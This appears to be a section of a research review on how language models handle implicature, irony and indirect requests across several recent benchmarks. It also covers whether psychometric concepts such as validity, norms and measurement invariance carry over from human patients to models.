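Researchers have been slow to repeat the older pragmatic batteries, perhaps because a current model would probably get full marks, which would not distinguish it from its rivals or from a healthy adult. GPT-4 was already in the normal range on the Italian metaphor, idiom and theory-of-mind tests in 2023, and most healthy people get full marks on most of APACS. This is only a guess, and it is least safe for tasks that go beyond written questions and answers, such as the five-minute APACS interview or the ABaCo film clips in an invented language. The text-only models of 2023 could not have attempted these tasks, but many newer models could, because they can process sound and video. Researchers who want to compare current models have mostly written new and harder tests.

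## How well do current models handle implicature and indirect requests on tests made for them?

On multiple-choice questions about what a character means, at least one 2026 model matches or beats educated native speakers. Models are less reliable when they must adjust to a particular speaker or to customs outside the English-speaking world. The evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. Several derive from one test that psychologists wrote for people.

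### A test for people becomes a test for models

In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) gave seven models the questions that Floyd and colleagues had written to study the components of pragmatic ability. The questions cover polite lies, indirect speech, irony, flouted maxims, metaphor, humour and coherence (whether two sentences make a sensible story), with 20 to 40 items for each.

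In one item, Nate's wife sees him getting ready to leave, gestures towards the overflowing garbage and says, "Are you going out?" The right answer is that she wants him to take the garbage out, and the literal distractor is that she wants to know his plans. The other two options, that she wants him to bring friends over or to spend more time with the family, attract test-takers who rely on loose associations with "going out" and ignore the garbage.

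Hu and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to each option number as the next piece of text, and counted the most probable number as the model's answer. They ran every item with the options in five different orders, because a model may favour the number 1 whatever option it labels.

The scores are now out of date, but the pattern of mistakes is less so. The strongest model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 2022, picked the right punchline only 55 percent of the time, and the smallest models did no better than chance. All the models had most trouble with humour, irony and flouted maxims. The 374 people in the comparison mostly chose the right answer, sometimes the literal one and rarely anything else. The smallest models chose almost at random, and somewhat larger ones preferred the literal reading. Text-davinci-002 had the same order of preference as people but chose the literal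 answer more often. The better models' typical mistake was to interpret the sentence correctly but miss the speaker's point, which is the error that a clinician looks for.

When Hu and colleagues shuffled the words or sentences of the stories, the best models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. These models may be relying more on telling words such as "angry" than on the course of events. Nobody tested people on the shuffled stories, so it isn't clear how much their scores would have dropped.

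### Does it help to explain Grice to a model?

By 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o did much better on the same questions but still had trouble with irony. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) tried to improve performance by putting a summary of Grice's theory in the prompt and telling the model to reason in line with it before answering. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent.

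| Instruction to GPT-4o | Irony | Flouted maxims | Indirect speech | All five kinds tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 69 | 76 | 93 | 84 |
| Think step by step first | 86 | 78 | 90 | 88 |
| Reason with a summary of Grice's theory | 92 | 89 | 95 | 94 |
| Reason with "Gricean theory", not explained | 90 | 83 | 95 | 90 |

With the summary, GPT-4o reached human accuracy on irony. Relevance theory is a later account in which hearers weigh what they gain from an interpretation against the effort it takes. A summary of that theory worked equally well for irony and slightly better for indirect speech (97 percent).

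Most of the gain on irony came from letting the model think before answering, which alone raised its score from 69 to 86. To see what the theory itself contributed, Sato and colleagues also ran the test with theories that should not help. Telling GPT-4o to reason with graph theory, a branch of mathematics, produced 84 percent overall, no better than asking for the bare answer. They also invented a theory in which a remark's meaning depends mainly on how far apart the speaker and hearer are standing. GPT-4o scored 87 percent when they described this theory and 90 percent when they mentioned only its impressive name, the same as when they mentioned only Grice's. Grice's name therefore has no special effect, but the summary of his theory seems to add about four points over the name alone and six over plain step-by-step thinking.

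The summary of Grice's maxims may help a model pass the test without improving its understanding. It describes a hearer who notices that a speaker's words don't fit the maxims and then looks for a nonliteral meaning. The literal option is always wrong in these questions, so this advice helps whether or not the model follows the story. The word "really" gives patients similar help on the Hinting Task. A fair check would need items where the speaker means exactly what she says, and the test has none.

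The test's 125 irony questions also appear to be only 25 items, each given with its options in five orders. If so, going from 69 to 92 percent means getting about six more items right.

### From short stories to television dialogue

The most recent benchmark, from November 2026, takes the same stories as its starting point. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, assembled 943 items in English and 943 in Mandarin Chinese. Each language has three kinds of material:

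- 165 short stories from the battery that Hu and colleagues used
- 718 two-line exchanges, such as "Are you a morning person?" with the reply "I'm more of a night owl", where the model decides whether the reply means yes or no
- 60 scenes from a television comedy, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese

Language models drafted the Chinese versions of the stories and exchanges, and human annotators corrected them, changing names, idioms and cultural references where a literal translation would have been misleading. Each language has its own original television scenes. Cao and colleagues shortened these scenes and renamed the characters, but kept the wording of the dialogue.

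The eight models tested include two from 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other six are downloadable models from 2024 and 2025, four of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Ten native speakers of each language also answered the questions about the television scenes. The scores are percentages.

| | Humour | Irony | Flouted maxims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English:** native speakers | 66 | 85 | 79 |
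| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 95 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62 | 85 | 65 |
| Average of all eight models | 42 | 54 | 53 |
| **Chinese:** native speakers | 67 | 90 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78 | 78 | 88 |
| Average of all eight models | 42 | 52 | 49 |

Every model did worse on the television scenes than on the short stories, where Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 97 percent in English and 95 percent in Chinese. Cao and colleagues conclude that strong performance in one setting does not necessarily carry over to another, which is true of most of the eight models. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest model, scored higher than the native speakers in five of the six comparisons and one point lower in the sixth, so its drop may mean only that the scenes are harder for everyone. The average across the eight models depends mostly on how many small and old models were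 in the sample.

The human scores are only a rough guide, however. Each is based on 20 items and ten volunteers from the University of Cambridge, who were told to go with their first, natural interpretation. The humour task counts the scriptwriters' punchline as the right answer, and people chose a different one about a third of the time, perhaps because they had a poor sense of humour or preferred another joke. Transcripts of *The Big Bang Theory* are also easy to find online, so a model trained on them could recognise the original line even with the names changed. Memorisation is less likely to explain results on irony and flouted maxims, because Cao and colleagues wrote those answer options themselves.

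Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse on the two-line exchanges than on the stories, scoring 86 percent in English and 89 percent in Chinese even though each item had only two possible answers. This set has no human scores for comparison, so some of the errors may come from debatable items. The format is close to Wilson and Bishop's cartoon test, where many adults disagreed with the answer key on the harder items. The model also had no "don't know" option for ambiguous replies.

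When the models went wrong, they usually took the speaker literally. On the English short stories, 79 percent of the classifiable mistakes were literal readings. On the Chinese irony scenes, literal readings accounted for 76 percent of the models' mistakes and 15 percent of people's, but the ten people made only about 20 mistakes in total, so their 15 percent represents three answers.

Asking a model to consider what the speaker thinks and wants before answering reduced the share of literal mistakes. Some of those answers became right, and others changed to a different wrong option. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, this instruction lowered the overall score by between one and two points, and asking for step-by-step reasoning also lowered it slightly. Cao and colleagues had switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning so that it wouldn't interfere with these instructions. The gains that Sato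 and colleagues got from GPT-4o may therefore not carry over to newer models, which have less room to improve and normally reason before answering.

### The same question in different situations

A test-taker can answer many of these items correctly by learning that the literal option is wrong. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) makes this much harder by keeping a question fixed and changing the situation around it. One of its 300 questions is "Have you done your homework?" If a stern father asks his daughter, who is playing a video game, he is telling her to stop and get to work. If a panicked student asks her classmates, she is letting them know that she hasn't done hers. The wrong options for one situation are right answers for the others, so the question alone doesn't determine the answer.

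GPT-4o wrote the situations and the intended meanings from examples and instructions. Arai and Ren then had people choose among the answers, and kept the 819 items on which at least four out of five agreed. The answer key uses the answer people agreed on, even where GPT-4o had intended a different one. Arai and Ren then tested twelve models on 400 hard items from this set.

| Test-taker | Correct on the 400 hard items |
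|---|---|
| People, average | 88% |
| OpenAI o3 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 62% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 45% |

This is the largest gap between people and leading models in any of the recent benchmarks, but Arai and Ren's choice of items exaggerates it. An item could be called hard because models and people had disagreed about it, which guarantees low scores for models. The human average could not have fallen below 80 percent if it comes from the same annotators whose agreement decided which items to keep, because at least four in five of them gave the keyed answer to every item. On all 819 items, GPT-4o reached 82 percent. The figures also need some caution because the paper's introduction names GPT-4o as the best model on the hard items, with 76 percent, but its table of results does not.

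The hard items still show one kind of mistake, which is reading more into a situation than it supports. People chose the meaning GPT-4o had intended on only 27 percent of these items. On the rest, GPT-4o overestimated how clearly its clues pointed to the hidden meaning. Arai and Ren observed the same tendency in the models that took the test, which often chose readings that were possible but stronger than the situation supported. Models before 2025 were mostly known for a different problem, being too literal.

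Arai and Ren tried telling models to be conservative, to be charitable about people's motives, or to work through the question, the situation and the speaker's likely intention in that order. These instructions helped the small models, and GPT-5 Nano improved from 41 to 73 percent on the full set. The larger models hardly changed.

### What happens when the usual inference fails

An implicature can be cancelled by changing the situation, or by having a speaker who doesn't follow the usual conventions, so that the hearer has to learn from experience what she means. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues built a game around the second case in *When Contextual Inference Fails* (March 2026) and reported results for three leading models of late 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

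The model builds structures out of coloured blocks by following instructions from two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Some instructions leave out a colour or a number, for example "Stack three red blocks" followed by "Build a yellow stack to the right." Most people would make the yellow stack three blocks high too. This kind of inference is always correct when Pia leaves something out, but wrong in eight cases out of twelve when Lisa does. After each turn the model finds out what the speaker wanted, so it can learn to rely on the inference with Pia and be wary of it with Lisa.

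In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. In the second, they could ask a question before building. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the usual inference with Pia | 98% | 89% | 92% |
| Made the usual inference with Lisa | 79% | 70% | 92% |
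| Drop in confidence with Lisa, incomplete instructions | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Questions to Pia per block of 20 instructions | 0.25 | 11.75 | 8.5 |
| Questions to Lisa per block of 20 instructions | 0 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Correct structures when allowed to ask | 73% | 86% | 89% |

All three models made the inference with Pia without examples, and all three stayed confident about complete instructions, whoever gave them. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also became clearly less sure of Lisa's incomplete instructions. These two models distinguished what Lisa said, which was reliable, from what she implicated by leaving things out, which was not.

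In the second experiment, they made little use of this. A guess that is right with probability *p* earns 20*p* − 10 points on average, and a question followed by a correct structure earns 5, so asking is better when *p* is below 75 percent. Guesses are always right with Pia but only about 33 percent of the time with Lisa, where they lose 3.3 points on average. A faultless builder who knew both speakers in advance would ask Pia nothing, ask about all twelve of Lisa's incomplete instructions, and earn 340 points. One who asked about every incomplete instruction would earn 280, and one who never asked would earn 240.

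Gemini 2.5 Pro asked both speakers about nearly every incomplete instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 asked Lisa only one more question than it asked Pia. GPT-5.1, whose confidence had dropped the most, asked almost no questions. It scored 73 percent, below the 80 percent it would have reached by always making the usual inference and building without error.

People did adjust to the difference between the two speakers. In an earlier experiment with the same instructions, half the participants asked at least one question, although nobody answered and asking didn't improve their results. Those participants asked questions on 37 percent of Lisa's turns and 28 percent of Pia's. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the models' figures, because the people had no points at stake.

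The game tests only one kind of inference, in very repetitive language. But it is valuable because nobody asks the model what a speaker means, so the model has to detect on its own that there is something to infer and that the inference has stopped working. Bila and colleagues chose these three models because, in a pilot, they could build accurately and showed some sensitivity to ambiguity, so other models of the time would probably have done worse.

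### Other languages, other conventions

In Cao and colleagues' benchmark, the four models from Chinese developers scored slightly higher in Chinese than in English (71 percent against 67), while the four from Google and Meta fell from 66 percent in English to 56 in Chinese. Nearly all of that drop came from Meta's Llama models. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 93 percent in both languages, so a strong enough model can do equally well in both, at least when both languages have enormous amounts of text.

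Indian languages are a harder case. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. For each language, one native speaker wrote the items and the whole team reviewed them. In September 2026 or shortly before, the team tested five models that anyone can download, from Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to Cohere's Command A with 111 billion. None was among the strongest models of the time.

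Much of the difficulty comes from customs that an outsider would also miss. A Hindi speaker who answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("Let's see, I'll try") is politely declining, much as someone might by saying "I have to work," but the models predicted that she would come. A Punjabi elder who tells a younger relative that he looks thin is expressing concern, but all five models took the remark as mockery.

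The models did better overall than these examples suggest. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, did best of the five, answering 86 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models chose a wrong answer, it was the literal one 59 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

Scores were much lower on a second kind of question, which asks the model whether a statement follows from a remark, contradicts it or does neither. Gemma 4 scored 43 percent, and between 22 and 44 percent on items about implicature, depending on the language. Guessing would give 33 percent. When the right label was "contradicts", models chose "follows" more than half the time.

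Singh and colleagues read this as a bias towards literal meaning, but the task itself may also contribute. In one example, a teacher tells Rahul that he has conquered a fort by passing his exam, which is a common Hindi way of congratulating someone. The model has to decide whether a statement that he won a real fort contradicts this. The statement contradicts what the teacher means but matches her literal words, so a model that has learned from other tests of this kind to judge sentences by their wording would answer wrongly even if it understood her. Scores from a few dozen Hindi speakers would help to settle this, but Singh and colleagues report none for either kind of question.

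### Indirect requests

Leading models almost always recognise an indirect request in a short written story. On the indirect-speech stories, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 97 percent in English and 100 percent in Chinese, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 93 and 98 percent. Even Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, scored 88 percent in English, though only 37 percent in Chinese. These results are consistent with those from the Hinting Task in 2023, on which GPT-4 outscored healthy adults.

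However, the set contains only 20 stories per language, and not all of them involve requests. In one, Dan accidentally trips Scott while playing and makes an excuse by saying, "Everybody's being wild."

The stories also may not require much inference. Hu and colleagues removed them and left only the remark and the question about it. Both people and models then did much worse on irony, because a reader can't tell whether "It is so pleasant here" is sincere without knowing that two children are fighting in the back seat. They did only a little worse on indirect speech. Hu and colleagues suggest that some indirect requests, such as "I am getting cold," are conventional enough to understand in isolation. A model can score well on such items by knowing what people usually want when they use a phrase.

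Orsini and Brunato's Italian study separated conventional requests from those that depend on the situation, and models had more trouble with the second kind. None of the benchmarks makes this distinction. The closest is the Indian material, where a phrase may be a convention in one community and unintelligible elsewhere. A Tamil host who asks a departing guest "enna avasaram" ("What is the rush?") is urging the guest to stay, but the models interpreted it as a question about an emergency. A Tamil mother who tells her guests to wet their hands before they go is inviting them to a meal. Three models interpreted this as telling them to go home and eat, and the other two as advice about hygiene.

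On the Tamil multiple-choice questions about requests, refusals and other speech acts, four of the five models scored between 33 and 44 percent, while Gemma 4 scored 89 percent. There were only about nine questions, but a difference of four or five is hard to explain by luck alone. Gemma 4 answered all the Hindi, Punjabi and Malayalam questions of this type correctly.

People also make indirect requests to the chatbot itself. Someone who types "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" probably wants to know how to fix it, without asking directly. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, wrote 30 messages of this sort. Ten implied a request for information, ten a request for advice or action, and ten mainly expressed a feeling, as in "I feel so relieved today." Fifty-one people and five models sorted the messages into these three types.

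GPT-4o chose the most common human label for 26 of the 30 messages, GPT-4 for 22, and GPT-3.5 for 10, the number expected from guessing. On the typical message, about 28 percent of people chose a label other than the most common one, so GPT-4o probably matched the most common label more often than the average participant did. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

In a second experiment, 84 people rated chatbots' replies to the messages on a five-point scale. For half the replies, Hota and Jokinen had told the model which type of message it was answering. This raised quality ratings by 0.4 points when the message implied a request for advice or action, and by 0.3 when it expressed a feeling. It made almost no difference for implied requests for information, perhaps because chatbots explain things anyway. The gains suggest that, without this help, the models had not been making full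 use of what the messages implied. The experiment doesn't measure whether models can infer what someone wants, since Hota and Jokinen supplied the answer.

### Do models see requests that aren't there?

A hearer can also fail by treating a plain remark as a hint, so the Montreal battery includes plain remarks. In the indirect-speech items of the story-based benchmarks, by contrast, the literal option is always wrong, so a model that took every remark as a hint would lose no points. High scores on these items therefore can't show that a model recognizes when a remark is meant literally.

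The clearest examples of models reading too much into a question come from Arai and Ren, and both involve conventional wordings. In one, a parent who earlier ignored a child's wish for louder music asks, with a sheepish look, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request, but a model interpreted it as an apology for not having considered the child's love of music. In the other, a confident older sibling asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model interpreted it as a contemptuous "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

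The mistakes came from o3 and a small Claude model. In both cases the model noticed a detail, the sheepish look or the confident manner, and read too much into it. Misreading the Punjabi elder as mocking her thin relative is a similar error. Arai and Ren say the tendency to see hostility recurs, but they don't give its frequency. They had also collected items on which models and people disagreed, so such errors were bound to turn up. How often current models invent a hint in ordinary conversation is unknown.

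How much harm the error does depends on what the chatbot can do. If it only answers questions, a user who remarks that her inbox is full may get unwanted tips on managing email. An assistant with access to her account might start deleting messages. The block-building game comes closest to measuring this kind of mistake because it penalizes a wrong guess more than a question. Two of the three models avoided the penalty by asking everyone about everything.

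### What the benchmarks kept from the clinic

All of these tests borrow something from clinical practice, though they differ in what they leave out.

| Test | Newest or strongest model | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | text-davinci-002 (2022) | Distractors coded by type of error; 374 people on the same items | Norms by age or education; explained answers; conversation |
| Sato and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) | The same distractors and human scores | The same, and a single standard wording of the instructions |
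| Cao and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | Coded distractors; ten native speakers per language, television scenes only | Human scores for the other items; norms; explained answers |
| Arai and Ren | o3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Distractors that would be right in another situation; human answers as the key | Norms; scoring of explanations; conversation |
| Bila and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Complete instructions as control items; a human comparison; some live exchange | Distractors; norms; any question about meaning |
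| Singh and colleagues | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters (2026) | Literal distractors; native-speaker authors | Human scores; norms; conversation |
| Hota and Jokinen | GPT-4o (2024) | Human labels; human ratings of replies | Distractors; norms; control items |

None of these studies includes the strongest models available in December 2026. Those models are likely to do well where the tested models did, since GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash already scored near the top of several scales. They are less certain to repeat the failures, because the results on varied situations and unreliable speakers come from 2025 models, and those on Indian languages come from models that were never the best available.

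The biggest omission in these tests is having models explain an expression in their own words. When patients do this, as on APACS, a clinician can see how they have misunderstood it. Almost every task in the table has the model choose an option or a label. The main exception is Singh and colleagues' translation task, in which a model puts an Indian-language remark into English without a list of answers to choose from. Native speakers rated 416 of these translations for accuracy, fluency and whether the implied meaning had survived. The program usually used to score translations automatically agreed well with the raters overall, but less well on items about implicature, where a translation could read smoothly and still lose the speaker's point.

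## Does a score mean the same thing for a model as for a person?

GPT-4 outscored healthy adults on the Hinting Task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash outscored native speakers on questions about irony. Neither result alone shows that a model understands speakers better than people do. A score is a count of answers, so inferring an ability from it requires an argument. Psychologists have had rules for judging such arguments since the 1950s.

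### From a score to an ability

Suppose a man who has had a stroke gets 9 of 15 items right on Figurative Language 1, the APACS task in which people choose the meaning of idioms, metaphors and proverbs. His clinician concludes that he will have trouble with such expressions at home. That conclusion depends on four steps:

1. The examiner gave and marked the items correctly, so the 9 is a fair record of what he did.
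2. He would do about as badly on other expressions of the same kind.
3. He does badly because he has trouble working out figurative meaning, and not because he is hard of hearing, tired or new to Italian.
4. The same trouble will affect him outside the clinic.

Reliability figures support step 2. Step 3 concerns construct validity, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained in a 1955 paper. They advised psychologists to state a theory of the ability, derive predictions from it and check them. They called this web of predictions a nomological network. For pragmatic competence, it might include the predictions that people with right-hemisphere damage score lower and that people who miss hints also tend to miss irony. A successful prediction supports the theory most when it would probably have failed if the theory were wrong.

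Samuel Messick added in 1989 that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself. APACS can be valid for detecting impairment in Italian adults but not for ranking Italian novelists. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) prefer a stricter definition by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores.

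Builders of benchmarks often skip these steps. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts read 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but only 53 percent gave evidence that the benchmark measured it. Thirty-two percent compared models with people, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These percentages are approximate, because two experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Most of the recent pragmatic benchmarks do include at least some answers from people.

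### Equal ability, equal chances

A clinician who compares a patient with the norms assumes that the test works the same way for both. Measurement invariance is the exact version of this assumption:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability of a score given a test-taker's ability and group, such as French speakers or language models. The right side is the probability given ability alone. When the two sides are equal for every score and every level of ability, knowing a test-taker's group doesn't help predict their score once we know their ability.

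On an invariant test, groups with the same ability get the same average score. Groups with different abilities can still have different averages, so stroke patients score lower than healthy people if their ability is lower. The Hinting Task would not be invariant if people who understand 80 percent of everyday hints averaged 16 points out of 20, while models that understand 80 percent averaged 12 because they kept adding that the story leaves the matter open. Applying the human norms to a model with 12 points would then greatly underestimate its ability. GPT-4's faux pas scores are close to a real example, because its answers to a yes/no question did not show an inference that its answers to a "more likely" question did.

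Nobody can count the hints that someone understands in daily life, so psychologists test invariance indirectly. They treat each answer as a sum:

answer = starting level + loading × ability + noise

An item's loading is how strongly the item is linked to the ability. Researchers estimate it separately for each group from the answers of many test-takers. If the loadings differ, the item does not measure the ability equally well in both groups.

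Sühr and colleagues compared people's and GPT-4's answers to a personality questionnaire. One statement, about being inventive, is supposed to reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36 percent of the variation in their answers (0.60²). Across 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6 percent.

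I would not put much weight on that comparison alone, because all 100 runs came from one model and so differed mainly by chance.

A hundred questionnaires completed by one person might not produce a factor loading of 0.60 either, and Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is debatable.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. Personality questionnaires include statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", so people who agree more with one kind should agree less with the other. Among 20,993 people, the correlation between agreement with the two kinds was −0.82. Among the models it was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other. Meyer and colleagues attribute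 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models to a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. This tendency was weaker in the most capable models but did not disappear.

These results do not carry over directly to tests of idioms or hints, because a personality questionnaire has no right answers, whereas on those tests knowing the answer can override a habit. But habits can still distort scores on pragmatic tests. If all the statements on a questionnaire point the same way, a worrier and someone who agrees with everything can get the same score. Similarly, if the literal option is always wrong, a model that understands the intended meaning and one that merely avoids literal options can get the same score. Llama 2's nearly perfect faux pas score came from a habit that happened to match the right answers.

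No published study appears to have tested a pragmatic battery such as Arcara and Bambini's APACS for invariance between people and models. Testing for invariance requires scores that vary, and most healthy people get nearly everything right on APACS. We can still examine, one at a time, the assumptions behind comparing a model's score with human norms.

### Which norms would apply?

The APACS norms are based on 119 healthy Italians, a population to which a model does not belong. In practice, it is unclear what age and how many years of education to enter for a model in the formula for Figurative Language 2.

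If we treat a model as three years old with no schooling, its expected score is 26.8 and the approximate cut-off is 22. If we instead count its training as 23 years of education, the most anyone in the sample had, its expected score is almost 32, above the task's maximum of 30, and the cut-off rises to about 27. A score of 26 would count as ordinary under the first assumption and impaired under the second.

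Age and schooling stand in for things that happen to people, such as slowing memory and years of reading. The formula describes how age and schooling relate to scores in one group of Italians, so it is no guide to the scores of a language model that has processed more text than any of them could read in a lifetime.

One way around the problem is to drop the norms and give the same questions to a new group of people, as Strachan and colleagues did. Another is to norm models against other models, but Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. Researchers also haven't agreed on whether a model counts as one test-taker or as a population, since it can answer the same question differently each time. And a percentile among 2024 models would be of little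 use to someone choosing a model in 2026.

### Are the easy items easy for models?

Mistakes on easy items are informative only if the items that are easy for healthy people are also easy for the test-taker. The CELF-5 stopping rule showed what can go wrong when they aren't.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, found a similar reversal on a much simpler task, repeating digits. They gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 downloadable models and compared the answers with published human data. People correctly repeated three digits backwards 96 percent of the time and nine digits forwards 33 percent of the time. The models scored 61 percent and 75 percent on the same two tests. The digits stay in a model's input, so it only has to copy them to repeat them forwards.

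Comparisons on school subjects and mathematics are less extreme. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 maths questions from 35 models' answers, and these estimates correlated at 0.34 with human difficulty ratings. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) also found weak correlations for most of the human measures it examined. Some of these measures are experts' opinions of how hard a question is, which may differ from how often people get it wrong.

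Test developers have a practical interest in this question because pilot studies with hundreds of people are expensive and a model would be a cheap substitute. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared 18 models with human test-takers in three subjects and found none reliable enough to replace people in pilot studies. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) gives a somewhat more favorable summary of the research. Models can preserve much of the human ranking of questions by difficulty, but how much varies widely between tests.

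The evidence for pragmatics is limited and partly encouraging. On Cao and colleagues' English television scenes, native speakers did best on irony, next best on flouted maxims and worst on humour. Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the average of all eight models showed the same order, though two orderings of three kinds of item will match by chance one time in six. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used a game in which one player gives a clue and another guesses where it belongs on a scale between two opposites. The best models' guesses correlated above 0.9 with people's. However, ChatGPT's trouble with physical metaphors on APACS is evidence of a difference between models and people.

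### Does failing one task predict failing another?

Clinicians can draw conclusions about many skills from tests of a few because people who do well on one skill tend to do well on others. In the APACS sample, for example, scores on Humor and Narratives correlated at 0.60.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked for a link between pragmatics and theory of mind in 48 downloadable models, using 16 sets of questions about pragmatics and 22 about theory of mind. Accuracy on the two kinds correlated at 0.68. However, the models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and almost any two measures will correlate in a group that varied, just as shoe size predicts vocabulary among children aged 3 to 13.

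Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore compared two ways of predicting a model's pragmatics score, both accounting for its size and type. Adding the model's theory-of-mind score gave better predictions than adding its score on two tests of general language ability. This is the best evidence that the link between pragmatics and theory of mind is not due to size alone. However, some of the link may come from a shared format, because the pragmatics and theory-of-mind questions were all multiple choice, while one of the two language tests consists of pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

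Hou and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. Two of their tasks, repeating digits and the n-back task, are standard measures of working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. In the n-back task, a person watches a series of letters and responds when the current one matches the letter two or three places back. Scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.32 among 345 people but at 0.08 among the models. The models' digit scores correlated more strongly with their scores on the Stroop task, in which people name a colour while ignoring a conflicting word (0.44, against 0.06 in people). If a person repeats digits poorly, a clinician can expect some trouble with n-back, but the same inference would often fail for a model.

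They also checked whether grouping the tasks by the abilities psychologists assign them to helps predict the scores of unfamiliar model families. About 15 percent of random groupings did at least as well. The evidence is not decisive, because the overall difference between how the tasks group for people and for models could still be due to chance.

The part that the models' scores had in common was closely tied to model size. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, likewise found one general factor behind the benchmark scores of 156 models. Sühr and colleagues suspect that such factors partly reflect how much computation went into training. If so, a low score on idioms may be a sign that a model is small rather than that it has a particular weakness in pragmatics.

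Success at understanding is also different from success at speaking. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) points out that most research tests models only as listeners, whereas APACS tests both understanding and speaking.

### Hearing, reading and remembering

An APACS examiner reads each story aloud, and the test-taker has to remember it to answer the questions, whereas a text model receives the story in writing and still has the text when it answers.

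A score on Hou and colleagues' version of a word-learning test measures memory in a person but copying in a model. The test-taker tries to recall a list of 16 words over five rounds. People recalled 7.2 words the first time and gained about 1.5 per round. The models recalled 13.5 the first time and did not improve, because the list stayed in view.

In one task from Haznitrama and colleagues, a player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. Several models scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures, even though they could see every earlier move. Unlike the people, whose trouble was remembering, these models had trouble using information they already had.

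The form of the answer matters too. In another task, based on Raven's matrices, the test-taker completes a pattern made of text symbols.

| Test-taker | Chose among eight answers | Wrote the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| People (nine per format) | 43.0% | 44.4% |

GPT-5 scored lowest of the three models in one format and highest in the other, while people did about equally well in both. The other two models, Grok 4 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4, ran with reasoning switched off. People found the usual picture version far easier, with about 81 percent correct in an earlier study, whereas models generally did better with text. Converting a test to text can therefore make it harder for people but easier for models.

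When a pragmatic test is given as text, the main loss is the examiner's voice. A flat reading of "These suitcases are a nuisance" gives fewer clues than a weary one, so a text model might be at a disadvantage. Researchers can check this by giving people the written version too, as Strachan and colleagues did. Hou and colleagues, who did not, acknowledge that the differences they found between people and models may come partly from the changes to the tasks.

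### Does the test-taker want to communicate?

The man with aphasia wanted another pencil after his examiner handed him a broken one, and the examiner could judge how well he got this across with the few words he had.

Aphasia batteries measure functional communication, the use of language to achieve something with other people. Roll and colleagues argue that this concept may not apply to models, because their social goals, if they have any, are quite different from human ones. Many tasks also require sight, hearing or gesture, and some batteries include questions about the patient's self-awareness and motivation. The scoring assumes patterns of difficulty that follow damage to particular parts of the brain.

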